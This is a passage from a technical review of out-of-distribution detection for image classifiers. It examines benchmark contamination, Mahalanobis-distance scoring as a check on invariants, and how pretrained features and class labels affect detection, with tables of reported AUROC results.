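Ahmed and Courville infer from the better detection that rotation made the features more "semantic", but they don't measure this separately in these experiments. Masking is an imperfect comparison because it raised accuracy only about a third as much as rotation did, so some of rotation's benefit may come from ordinary improvements in generalisation. The small gain on hounds also fits the previous section's argument about surrogate tasks. A network can detect that a dog is upside down without identifying its breed, so predicting rotation does little to teach it what distinguishes a beagle from a bloodhound. Whether a feature counts as semantic also changes between these tests, since breed is semantic for the hounds but a nuisance factor in CIFAR-10, where every breed is labelled "dog".

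### Grainy images and hidden dogs

Other researchers still combined datasets but tried to remove the irrelevant differences. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted the test images by content instead of by source. They found that 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images, including images of six dog breeds, showed CIFAR-10 classes, and they counted these images as in-distribution.

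Yang, Wang and colleagues also noticed that older tests had shrunk the OOD images by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies individual pixels and leaves a grainy picture. They switched to bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels and produces images as smooth as those in CIFAR-10. They introduced the changes one at a time and tested ODIN, the energy score and MCD, a method that trains two classifiers to disagree about OOD images. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that each detector missed at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

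| Tiny ImageNet images used as OOD | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images, grainy | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Validation images, grainy | 14.3 | 22.8 | 59.1 |
| Validation images, smooth | 49.9 | 45.6 | 61.5 |
| Validation images, smooth, sorted by content | 55.0 | 50.6 | 68.6 |

Most of the drop in performance came before the images were sorted by content. Moving the familiar objects to the normal side added five to seven points of error and changed AUROC by no more than half a point. For ODIN and the energy score, the largest increase in error came from smoother resizing, which doesn't affect what an image shows. This supports Ahmed and Courville's suspicion more directly than their colour model did, because these were neural detectors with almost perfect published scores.

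Much of the apparent progress over softmax confidence also disappeared on the new tests. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 89.3% across six OOD sets, compared with 82.0% for ODIN and 83.8% for the energy score. But at the 95% threshold, softmax confidence missed 58% of OOD images, while ODIN missed 52% and the energy score 50%, so the ranking depended on the measure. A version of the benchmark that supplies extra unlabelled training images, some familiar and some not, is still in use. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting those images into normal and OOD sets and discarding doubtful cases.

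The OOD sets in ImageNet tests contained more objects from the in-distribution classes, because ImageNet's thousand classes cover much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each common OOD set and counted those that showed an object from an ImageNet class.

| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet class (%) |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
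| Species | 57.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some overlaps are visible in the class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others are accidental, such as the zebras among the "striped" textures. Both kinds penalise good detectors. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as correct. On Species, more than 85% of the images counted as wrongly accepted by one strong detector did contain a familiar object.

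Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image themselves. They count an image as OOD only if it contains no ImageNet object, even in the background. The flying fox image is therefore in-distribution, because it also shows oranges. That suits a system that lists every object in view, but a zoologist looking for unfamiliar animals would want the image flagged as OOD. Cleaning a benchmark therefore means choosing a context as well as correcting mistakes.

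Some of NINCO's classes remain very difficult. The best detector accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The network could learn to distinguish fur seals from sea lions, because a version with more detailed labels identified 92% of the fur seals correctly.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple artificial images, and some that did well on photographs failed badly. With one common network, the detector based on Mahalanobis distance classified every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution. A failed camera could produce such images, so a clean test of new classes is not enough for a system that must also detect equipment faults.

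### New classes from the same collection

NINCO still draws most of its images from outside ImageNet, so a detector might exploit differences between the sources. *ImageNet-OOD* avoids this by taking new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual thousand classes come. It excludes every class that contains one of the thousand or is contained in one, as "frozen dessert" contains "ice cream". It also excludes pairs that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as viola and violin. Manual selection and review took 26 hours and produced a dataset of 31,807 images in 637 classes.

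They then measured how much newer scores improve on softmax confidence, averaging AUROC over 13 networks. They used OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, for comparison.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Largest raw score | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| ViM (features and raw scores) | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH-B (simplified features) | 90.1 | 79.5 |

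Gains of three to six points on OpenImage-O shrank to less than one point or vanished. The largest raw score kept a gain of 0.7 points, although it ranked the new images about the same as softmax confidence did. The gain came from giving more normal scores to familiar images that the classifier had got wrong. Someone who wants to catch the classifier's errors would prefer those images to look suspicious.

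Another experiment used five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every score should perform at chance. The scores did so on the ImageNet-OOD images, but they consistently ranked blurred photographs as OOD and noisy ones as normal. Part of a detector's response to image quality can therefore arise without any learning. In trained networks, changes of style also affected the scores more than new classes did. When the normal images were sketches of familiar classes and the OOD images were photographs of new classes, all nine scores tested had an AUROC below 50%, meaning that they usually ranked the sketch as more abnormal than the photograph.

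ImageNet's hierarchy classifies living things inconsistently (for example, it does not list cattle as herbivores), so the cleaning excluded all organisms from *ImageNet-OOD*'s new classes. The benchmark therefore can't test how well methods detect new species, which was one of Ahmed and Courville's main applications.

Inspection also cannot settle which distinction a network has learned. A network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat is then a new class according to the labels, but only an unusual animal according to the distinction the network learned. *ImageNet-OOD* handles this by choosing the most general categories that still separate the thousand classes and removing anything that falls inside them.

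### Do the rankings survive?

The old tests would still be useful for choosing a detector if cleaner tests lowered every score but kept the detectors in the same order. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) report roughly this pattern in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They generated OOD images with a neural network rewarded for staying visually close to the training images and for making several classifiers disagree about the label. Detectors almost always scored lower on these images than on the conventional OOD sets other than Species, but a detector that did better on one test generally did better on the others too.

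This supports the conventional tests less than it appears to. The generated images contain oddly arranged patches of familiar objects, so they may differ from photographs in texture as well as content. That could explain why the largest raw score beat softmax confidence by three to six points on them, but by only 0.7 points on the new classes in *ImageNet-OOD*. Mukhoti and colleagues also argue that their test predicts performance in real use because it agrees with the conventional tests. The argument holds only if the conventional tests predict that performance, which Ahmed and Courville dispute.

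Rankings of detectors are less stable on real photographs. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance was the best method with one pretrained network and often worse than softmax confidence with others. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found similar reversals among detectors that use models trained on captioned images. Changing the subject of the images, or only the underlying model, changed which detector came first, and in 33 of 39 comparisons the winner was not statistically tied with another detector. A published ranking is therefore poor evidence about a new application unless the images and the network resemble those in the test.

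Cleaner tests are not always harder. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tried 21 detectors with one strong network, and the best missed 12% of the OOD images in a cleaned collection of older sets, 17% in NINCO and 19% in ImageNet-OOD. On the paper's own benchmark, which takes its images from ImageNet's validation set, the best detector missed about 65%. As with CIFAR-10, detection was hardest when normal and abnormal images came from the same collection, though the choice of classes may explain some of the difference.

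### A trained class in the OOD set

Holding out a class can itself introduce errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) tested a detector that switched off parts of a network and measured how its features responded. On a benchmark of documents where memos were the unfamiliar class, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. Simpler distance scores reached only 55.5% and 63.4%, yet a linear classifier given the labels separated memos from the other documents perfectly.

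The network had been trained on memos, and the normal documents used to fit the detector also included memos. The detector correctly classified them as normal, but the benchmark counted this as failure. When Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. The plain Mahalanobis distance reached 93.7%, so the more elaborate detector had no advantage on the corrected test.

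Balachandran used the contradiction to build a test for such leaks. It flags a benchmark if a classifier with labels can separate the OOD class with an AUROC of at least 95%, while the better of two label-free distance scores stays below 65%. On constructed cases, the test caught 18 of 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. A more reliable check is to refit the detector without the suspect class, leaving the network unchanged. In the leaked cases, this raised the better distance score's AUROC from 25–78% to 81–100%.

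The rule flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, the one with CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the pair rather than a leak, because CIFAR-10's broad categories overlap with CIFAR-100's narrower ones. The usual test avoids this kind of leak because its OOD images come from a separate dataset. Leaks are more likely in held-out-class tests, where the researcher has to remove the class from both the network's training set and the detector's.

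## How much context do pretrained features supply?

Most of the label-free detectors described so far learn only from the in-distribution images. A detector can instead take its features from a network pretrained on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, and use the unlabelled in-distribution images only to learn which feature values are normal. In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) agree with Ahmed and Courville that OOD detection is too broad to be meaningful without context, and assume that general features provide this context.

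Borrowed features had already worked well in practice. In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) took a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They stored its feature vectors for the training images and scored a new image y by its average squared distance to the k nearest of them:

d(y) = (1/k) Σ ‖f − f_y‖²,

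where f_y is the feature vector of y and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours f. Two neighbours usually worked best. The table compares this detector with MHRot, which trains on the normal images to predict how far someone has rotated or shifted them. Each test treats one class as normal and the others as abnormal, and the figures are average AUROC in per cent.

| Images | MHRot | Nearest neighbours, ImageNet features |
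|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| Flowers | 65.9 | 93.9 |
| Birds | 64.4 | 95.2 |
| Aerial photographs | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| White blood cells | 60.5 | 82.9 |

The flower classes had only ten training images each, which is very few for learning features from scratch. Predicting rotation is also a poor surrogate task for blood cells and aerial photographs, which have no natural upright position. Images of these two kinds don't look much like ImageNet photographs, so the pretrained features were useful well beyond the kind of images they were trained on.

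Bergman and colleagues call the question of whether a detector built on ImageNet-pretrained features is supervised "purely philosophical", because anyone can download the network for free. But the labels still matter for context, because people sorted ImageNet by the objects in its images, so a network trained on those labels learned mainly to tell objects apart.

### Pentagons and invariants

Doorenbos and colleagues illustrate their definition of OOD with simple drawings. In one training set, every image shows a white pentagon on a black background, always at the same angle. In another, the white shapes have various numbers of sides, but all of them are upright and centred. Labels and unlabelled images lead to opposite verdicts on the test drawings:

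| Training images | Test image | Verdict from labels | Verdict from unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagons at one angle | Pentagon at another angle | Accept, because it is a pentagon | Flag, because the angle never varied |
| Upright shapes of several kinds | Upright pentagon | Flag, because the class is new | Accept, because the shape always varied |

An invariant is a property that stays constant across the training set, and an image is OOD if it breaks at least one invariant. Properties that vary across the training set are irrelevant to whether an image is OOD. A density score would penalise a rare dog breed such as the otterhound, but under this definition the otterhound is in-distribution because it has everything the other dogs have in common.

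The features determine which invariants a detector can find. If they record only the number of sides and the colour, the detector can't take the pentagon's angle into account.

### From invariants to the Mahalanobis distance

A network's features don't come with names like "angle", so the detector has to find the invariants numerically. Let f₁ to f_N be the feature vectors of the N training images. An exact invariant is a function g that is zero for all of them but not for every possible vector. Real images are too noisy for this, so Doorenbos and colleagues look for functions g₁, g₂ and so on that are nearly zero. For each one they

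minimise (1/N) Σ g_k(f_i)²,

subject to two conditions at every training point: the gradient of g_k has length 1, and it is perpendicular to the gradients of all the functions already found. Without the first condition, multiplying any function by a tiny number would make it look invariant. The second prevents the procedure from finding the same invariant twice. The score of a new feature vector f is

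s² = Σ g_k(f)² / e_k,

where e_k is the average of g_k² over the training images. A violation therefore counts for more if the property hardly varied in training.

The problem has a simple solution if g is linear, meaning g(f) = aᵀf + b. The gradient is then a everywhere, so the conditions require perpendicular directions of length 1. The best b is −aᵀμ, where μ is the mean of the training features, and the quantity left to minimise is aᵀΣa, the variance of the training features along a. The solutions are the principal components of the data, starting with the direction of least variance. Each e_k equals the variance λ_k along its component, so the score becomes

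s² = Σ (a_kᵀ(f − μ))² / λ_k = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose one component records shape with a variance of 0.01, and another records colour with a variance of 4. A deviation of 1 in shape adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the score, but the same deviation in colour adds only 1/4 = 0.25. Shape gets more weight because the training images varied less in shape, not because anyone specified that shape matters more.

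An invariant can also be a relation between features that each vary. Suppose two features record the heights of the left and right ends of a bottle cap. The bottles differ in height, so each feature has a variance of 1, but the correlation between them is 0.98. The variance is then 1.98 along the direction where both ends rise together, and 0.02 along the direction where one rises and the other falls. A slightly taller bottle, with both ends up by 0.5, scores 0.5/1.98 = 0.25. A crooked cap, with one end up by 0.5 and the other down by 0.5, scores 0.5/0.02 = 25. A detector that scaled each feature separately would give both bottles a score of 0.5.

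Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) found such relations important before anyone described them as invariants. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, they tested ImageNet features on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of intact and defective products and materials. At the best layer of one network, plain distance from the mean had an AUROC of 82.9%. Scaling each feature separately raised it to 85.1%, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 96.7%. Their full detector, which Doorenbos and colleagues call MahaAD, adds up this distance over several layers and leaves the network unchanged.

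Rippel and colleagues also removed principal components to see which ones the detector needed:

| Components kept | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 94.8 |
| Highest-variance components, holding 99% of the variance | 89.6 |
| Lowest-variance components, holding 1% | 95.6 |
| Lowest-variance components, holding 0.01% | 94.0 |

At one layer, the last row corresponds to about 16 components out of 272. Doorenbos and colleagues found a similar pattern in four experiments with another network. When they added components from the lowest variance upwards, performance levelled off after as little as 3% of the variance. From the highest variance downwards, it took more than 80%. (Which components help most can still depend on the OOD images.)

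These results suggest why pretraining helps. A feature that responds to cracks is almost constant across intact bottles, which makes it a good invariant. But as Rippel and colleagues point out, a network trained only on intact bottles is unlikely to learn such a feature. An ImageNet network may have learned it from other objects.

### Seventy-three experiments

Doorenbos and colleagues compared ten detectors in 73 experiments, which they grouped into five tasks. In thirty experiments, one class of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 was normal and the other classes were abnormal. Fifteen used the defects in MVTec AD, and seven used medical images. One tested CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and the other twenty tested photographs or infographics from DomainNet against images in other styles. The table gives the AUROC (%) for some of the detectors.

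| Detector | Average over tasks | House numbers | Styles | One class | Defects | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 47.0 | 8.8 | 34.5 | 53.8 | 82.0 | 55.8 |
| CFlow | 61.6 | 6.6 | 61.8 | 75.0 | 95.7 | 68.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 | 91.2 | 86.2 | 76.7 |
| MSCL | 84.1 | 88.3 | 74.4 | 96.3 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| MahaAD, ResNet-101 | 86.5 | 94.3 | 78.6 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 75.7 |
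| MahaAD, EfficientNet-b4 | 89.3 | 96.2 | 83.8 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 76.8 |

MahaAD's best average, 89.3%, is far above Glow's 47.0%, but Glow models pixels and uses no pretrained features. CFlow is a better baseline for judging MahaAD's scoring method, because it fits a normalizing flow to features from a pretrained ResNet-101. CFlow detected defects best but did worst on house numbers, at 6.6%, so good features don't guarantee a good detector.

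Averaging by task exaggerates MahaAD's lead over its closest rivals. One rival, MSCL, adapts a pretrained network to the normal images. When both methods use ResNet-101, MahaAD leads MSCL by 2.4 points if each task counts equally, but by only 0.7 points (86.8% to 86.1%) if each experiment does. The task average gives the single house-number experiment a fifth of the weight, and this accounts for more than seven points of MahaAD's nine-point lead over nearest neighbours.

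The stronger argument for MahaAD is its consistency, since every other method in the table did badly on at least one task. It is also quick to fit, processing CIFAR-10 in about 90 seconds, whereas one method that learned its features from scratch took more than 12 hours.

### Does a new class break an invariant?

Doorenbos and colleagues left two common tests out of this benchmark, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the held-out-class test that Ahmed and Courville recommend. If every training image shows a cat, "cat" is an invariant and a dog violates it. But if they show nine different classes, the class is no longer constant, so a tenth class should be as acceptable as the pentagon among the assorted shapes. House numbers should remain abnormal however many classes are in the training set, because they also differ from CIFAR-10 in general appearance.

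To test this, they trained detectors on increasing numbers of CIFAR-10 classes while keeping the number of images constant. MahaAD, MSCL and nearest neighbours all became worse at detecting new classes. Only MahaAD still detected house numbers and handwritten digits as well as before. Bergman and colleagues had already found that the AUROC of nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.5% with one normal class to 71.7% with nine normal classes and one held out. They regard both situations as realistic.

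Without labels, a detector has no information showing that the nine classes are meant to be a complete list. But the operators of a wildlife website still need to detect unfamiliar species, and excluding the test doesn't help them. It also makes the benchmark's averages less informative about detecting new classes in varied collections.

The exclusion also does not follow from the general definition of an invariant. Suppose a feature f equals −1 for cats and 1 for cars, in equal numbers, and 0 for a new class. The mean over cats and cars is 0, so the linear score for the new class is 0, the most normal possible score. But the nonlinear function g(f) = (f² − 1)/2 is zero for cats and cars and −1/2 for the new class. Its gradient has length 1 at both training values, as the definition requires. "Belongs to a known class" can therefore be an invariant if g can be nonlinear.

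Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) use curved functions in a later paper, *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For example, points on an arc around the origin vary in every straight direction, but their distance from the origin is constant. A flexible network could make almost anything look constant by squashing the feature space, so they use a network that preserves volume.

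This improved the average on the 73 experiments only slightly, from 86.5% to 87.2%, and adding a nearest-neighbour score raised it to 87.9%. The combined detector scored 85.8% on defects, compared with 91.3% for MahaAD. On six datasets of numerical tables, it averaged 93.5%, compared with 82.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, though nearest neighbours alone reached 91.4%. Doorenbos and colleagues suggest that invariants in deep image features are already linear to some extent. The new method became worse at detecting new classes as the number of training classes grew, so it apparently did not learn "belongs to a known class" as an invariant.

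Better features have since made new classes detectable with linear invariants. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses features from DINOv3, a family of networks pretrained without labels, and fits one mean and one covariance matrix to all the training images, regardless of class. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and both of its OOD sets contain new classes that are hard to detect. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

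| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Base | 92.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Large | 97.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 |

This is possible partly because the averages of ten classes can differ in at most nine independent directions, while the Base model's feature vectors have 768 dimensions. Many directions can therefore stay nearly constant across all ten classes, and a new class may differ along them. For instance, the new class might have wings when none of the training classes do.

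These results weaken the case for excluding new classes from tests of label-free detectors. They also show that whether a new class counts as out-of-distribution under the definition depends on the network, because the class may break a strong invariant with one network and none with another.

### Grass is an invariant too

The larger problem with the proposal is that an invariant may be a feature nobody cares about. In the pentagon example, Doorenbos and colleagues list "background = black" as an invariant, along with the number of sides. By the same reasoning, if every dog in the training set stands on grass, then grass is an invariant and a brown dog on snow is OOD.

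The definition selects one of the eight possible rules for the dog park's folder, the one that monitors species, coat colour and ground together. This rule is the only answer once the features are fixed, but it flags every difference that the features record, so each employee still gets a false alarm. Doorenbos and colleagues accept this in their later paper, where they say that a detector should identify any shift in distribution.

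Such alarms also raise scores on their benchmark. In ten of the twenty DomainNet experiments, the OOD images show the same classes as the training images in a different style. A detector that recognised the objects perfectly and ignored style, as Ahmed and Courville recommend, would score about 50% on these ten.

A detector based on soft invariants also ranks the differences, and the ranking depends on how much each property happened to vary in the folder. Suppose the ground feature has a variance of 0.04 and the animal feature, which varies a little between breeds, has a variance of 0.25. If the snow and the cat each cause a deviation of 1, the dog on snow scores 1/0.04 = 25 and the cat on grass scores 1/0.25 = 4. Adding dogs on sand and gravel to the folder might raise the ground variance to 1, and the dog on snow would then score 1, below the cat on grass.

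The gatekeeper could therefore supply context by collecting images of dogs on many kinds of ground, and the groundskeeper by collecting images of many kinds of animal on grass. Another option is to remove the feature directions that encode the ground, but someone must first decide that the ground is a nuisance factor. Without one of these steps, the conflict between the two employees remains.

### Features that record too much

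A network that records more properties is less likely to miss the one that matters, but the extra properties can make a change in it harder to detect. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) analyse this trade-off in *No Free Lunch*. They assume d independent attributes, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in normal data. An anomaly shifts one attribute by Δ and leaves the others unchanged. The detector uses the squared distance from the mean, which here equals the squared Mahalanobis distance.

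Each attribute adds 1 to a normal image's score on average, with a variance of 2. Normal scores therefore have mean d and variance 2d, while the anomaly raises the mean by only Δ². Measured in standard deviations of the normal scores, the gap is

Δ² / √(2d),

which shrinks as attributes are added. Reiss and colleagues prove that, at a fixed false-alarm rate, the detector's advantage over guessing falls in proportion to 1/√d. For an anomaly of three standard deviations, the AUROC is about 97% with one attribute, 67% with 100 and 56% with 1,000.

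The score divides by the variance, so a given deviation counts for little along a high-variance component. But ordinary variation along that component still adds 1 to the average score, as it does for every other component. This qualifies a claim by Doorenbos and colleagues that weak invariants contribute so little to the score that a detector can safely keep all of them.

The theorem is less of a problem for strong invariants. In the earlier example, a deviation of 1 in shape is ten standard deviations, so Δ² is 100. Even with 1,000 attributes, the AUROC would be about 93%. Rich features therefore mainly hide anomalies that are modest compared with normal variation.

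Reiss and colleagues also fitted a nearest-neighbour detector to the medical records of healthy patients and tested whether it flagged people with diabetes. Performance improved as they added the four most relevant measurements, such as glucose, then fell as they added each of the other four.

For images, they compared two ways of using the same pretrained features. One was nearest-neighbour distance. The other was a linear classifier that had seen labelled anomalies, which shows whether the features contain the relevant information at all. In each test, the training faces shared one value of an attribute, such as one hair colour, and faces with other values were abnormal. These are the AUROCs (%) for DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv3:

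| Attribute | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier with labelled anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100 | 100 |
| Head angle | 99.9 | 100 |
| Expression | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Hair colour | 58.5 | 87.1 |
| Beard style | 60.6 | 94.2 |

The features contained a good deal of information about expression, hair and beards, but differences in other attributes obscured it. In label blindness, by contrast, the information is missing. A user who knew that beards mattered could recover most of the signal with labelled examples. Nearest-neighbour distance gives no extra weight to properties that stay constant in training, so the Mahalanobis distance might do better on these tests.

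Context about the wrong attribute helped little. In a related test with several normal expressions, Reiss and colleagues trained a network further using labels for the normal faces. Expression labels gave an AUROC of 70.8% for detecting new expressions, but identity labels gave 55.3%, about the same as using no labels.

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) draws from this work the general principle that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. Following this principle requires some guess about the anomalous attribute, since nobody has specified it. The paper concludes that no single pretrained representation will suit every task.

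### Newer networks

Larger versions of DINOv3 detected new classes better. That is consistent with this conclusion, because the tests involved new objects or different kinds of image, which general pretraining is likely to represent well. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports a similar connection for anomaly detection. Across pretrained networks, performance closely followed how well a simple classifier could recognise ImageNet classes from the networks' features (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit).

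The type of pretraining matters as well as its scale. The worst features in that comparison came from MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) had already found that MAE did worse than DINO with nearest neighbours, even at telling apart very different animals.

Pretrained networks can supply enough context for some tasks almost by themselves. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) reports an AUROC of 96.1% on MVTec AD for a detector that used DINOv3 features and a single normal reference image. One image can't show which properties vary among normal images, so the context must have come almost entirely from the pretraining and the detector's design. That design included the choice of layer, and the tenth layer worked best, ahead of the sixth and the twelfth.

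General features can still omit what an inspector needs. *ADPretrain* (2025) trained features specifically to represent defects and used them in place of those from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. For PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with normal ones, this raised the AUROC from 82.8% to 92.9% on VisA, another collection of defects. But the AUROC of PaDiM, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, fell from 96.6% to 95.2% on a third collection.

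The Mahalanobis distance is also sensitive to the choice of network. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 models and linked differences in performance to the lengths of the feature vectors. In some models the lengths vary too much for a bell curve to describe the data well, and rescaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) finds that the shape of the in-distribution features strongly predicts how well the distance will work. Measuring this shape helps a user choose a network without examples of OOD images, but it doesn't show which differences between images matter to the user.

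Pretrained features can supply much more context for one medical imaging task than for another. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) compares nine detectors on features from a general-purpose network. The paper's own detector compresses and reconstructs the feature vector, then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error. After training on adult chest X-rays, it detected children's X-rays with an AUROC of 94.0%. It reached only 59.2% on a skin-lesion test that treated non-melanocytic lesions as normal and melanocytic ones, which arise from pigment-producing cells, as abnormal. The other eight detectors scored between 49% and 58% on that test.

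The skin-lesion training set was varied and had only 1,535 images, so the features may not be the only cause. The method from *Mahalanobis++* generally did worse on the X-rays and skin lesions when Di Salvo and colleagues used a larger network, with 768 features instead of 384. They think this is probably because the covariance matrix is harder to estimate in more dimensions. It has 295,296 separate entries with 768 features, compared with 73,920 with 384.

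## Are class labels or sample outliers enough?

Class labels give a detector context that general pretraining cannot. Suppose the dog park's folder contained dogs and cats, some on grass and some on gravel. The gatekeeper would label the photographs by animal and the groundskeeper by ground, so the same training procedure would give them networks with different features. Labels help in this way only if they vary. Every photograph in the actual folder shows a dog on grass, so a classifier could label every input "dog" and make no mistakes on the folder without learning anything about dogs.

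Labels improve detection in practice. In Yang, Yu and Desell's adjacent test, for example, softmax confidence from a classifier trained with labels beat every detector trained only on the unlabelled images. But labels describe only the known classes, and a detector needs features that distinguish those classes from unknown ones.

### When labels improve the features

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, compare learning with and without labels by representing the training set as a graph. Its points are the images and altered copies of them, such as crops and recoloured versions. Without labels, two copies have a strong link if they are likely to come from the same original. Labels add links between copies of different images in the same class. If Ã is the matrix of link strengths, rescaled to limit the influence of images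 with many links, the features F minimise

‖Ã − FFᵀ‖².

Each row of F is the feature vector of one image, and each entry of FFᵀ is the dot product of two rows, so strongly linked images tend to get similar features. A neural network can learn equivalent features by pulling the features of linked copies together and pushing those of other pairs apart. This training uses no OOD images, and their features depend on their links to the training images.

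In one example, the known classes are two cat breeds, the Ragdoll and the Sphynx. A Scottish Fold resembles both, so without labels its features overlap with theirs. Labels make the features of each known breed cluster more tightly, which makes the Scottish Fold easier to separate. A dog's features are already far from the cats' without labels, so labels help less.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the benefit of labels. This bound is larger when the OOD images are strongly linked to the training images, as in near OOD. It is also larger when the training images have few links to each other without labels, and when altering one training image is likely to produce something similar to another.

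Experiments with CIFAR-100 as the training data fit the theory. Du, Sun and Li tested the features by training a linear classifier to separate in-distribution images from OOD ones. Class labels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images from 85.9% to 89.0%, but made almost no difference for house numbers, which the features separated nearly perfectly without labels. In a harder version, they trained the classifier with random photographs in place of images from the OOD test set. Labels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, to 67.7%, compared with an average gain of about 6 points on far-OOD sets.

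The theorem doesn't guarantee that an ordinary detector will benefit. The linear classifier receives examples of OOD images, so its error measures whether the features contain useful information, which a detector without such examples might not find. The theorem also compares only upper limits on this error with and without labels. Even with labels and the random photographs, the classifier missed 91% of CIFAR-10 images at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

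### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Distance scores measure how unusual an image's features are and confidence scores measure how sure the classifier is, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different source, which is what a detector is supposed to determine.

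Training with labels rewards features that differ between the known classes, but a detector often needs the features those classes share. For example, all cars and trucks have wheels, so training a network to tell them apart doesn't reward the network for representing wheels. Having wheels is an invariant in the terms of the previous section, and it would be a good way to detect that a dog is neither a car nor a truck.

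Li and colleagues trained a small network on the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10 and gave it photographs of dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", with the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate these dogs from trucks. They also trained a larger network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

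These networks were trained to distinguish only two or three classes. A network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes has to learn many more distinctions, so Li and colleagues also tested four ImageNet classifiers. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, from a collection of textures, and from iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. Li and colleagues wanted to know how much of the Mahalanobis distance's error came from missing information and how much from weighting the wrong features.

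To estimate the missing information, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from features of both ImageNet and the OOD set being tested. On images it had not seen, even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, but this is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one cannot.

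To estimate the effect of irrelevant features, they computed the principal components of the combined ImageNet and OOD features and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This improved every model, by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the four models, both vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The features therefore contained much of the necessary information, but the distance also included many directions irrelevant to the OOD set.

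No detector could achieve this gain without examples of the OOD images, because the choice of components depended on them. With one of the transformers, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist. The 10-point gain is therefore better read as the benefit of knowing which anomalies to expect than as a general improvement in detection. The result also agrees with Reiss and colleagues' finding that irrelevant attributes can hide a relevant one.

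### More models, more data

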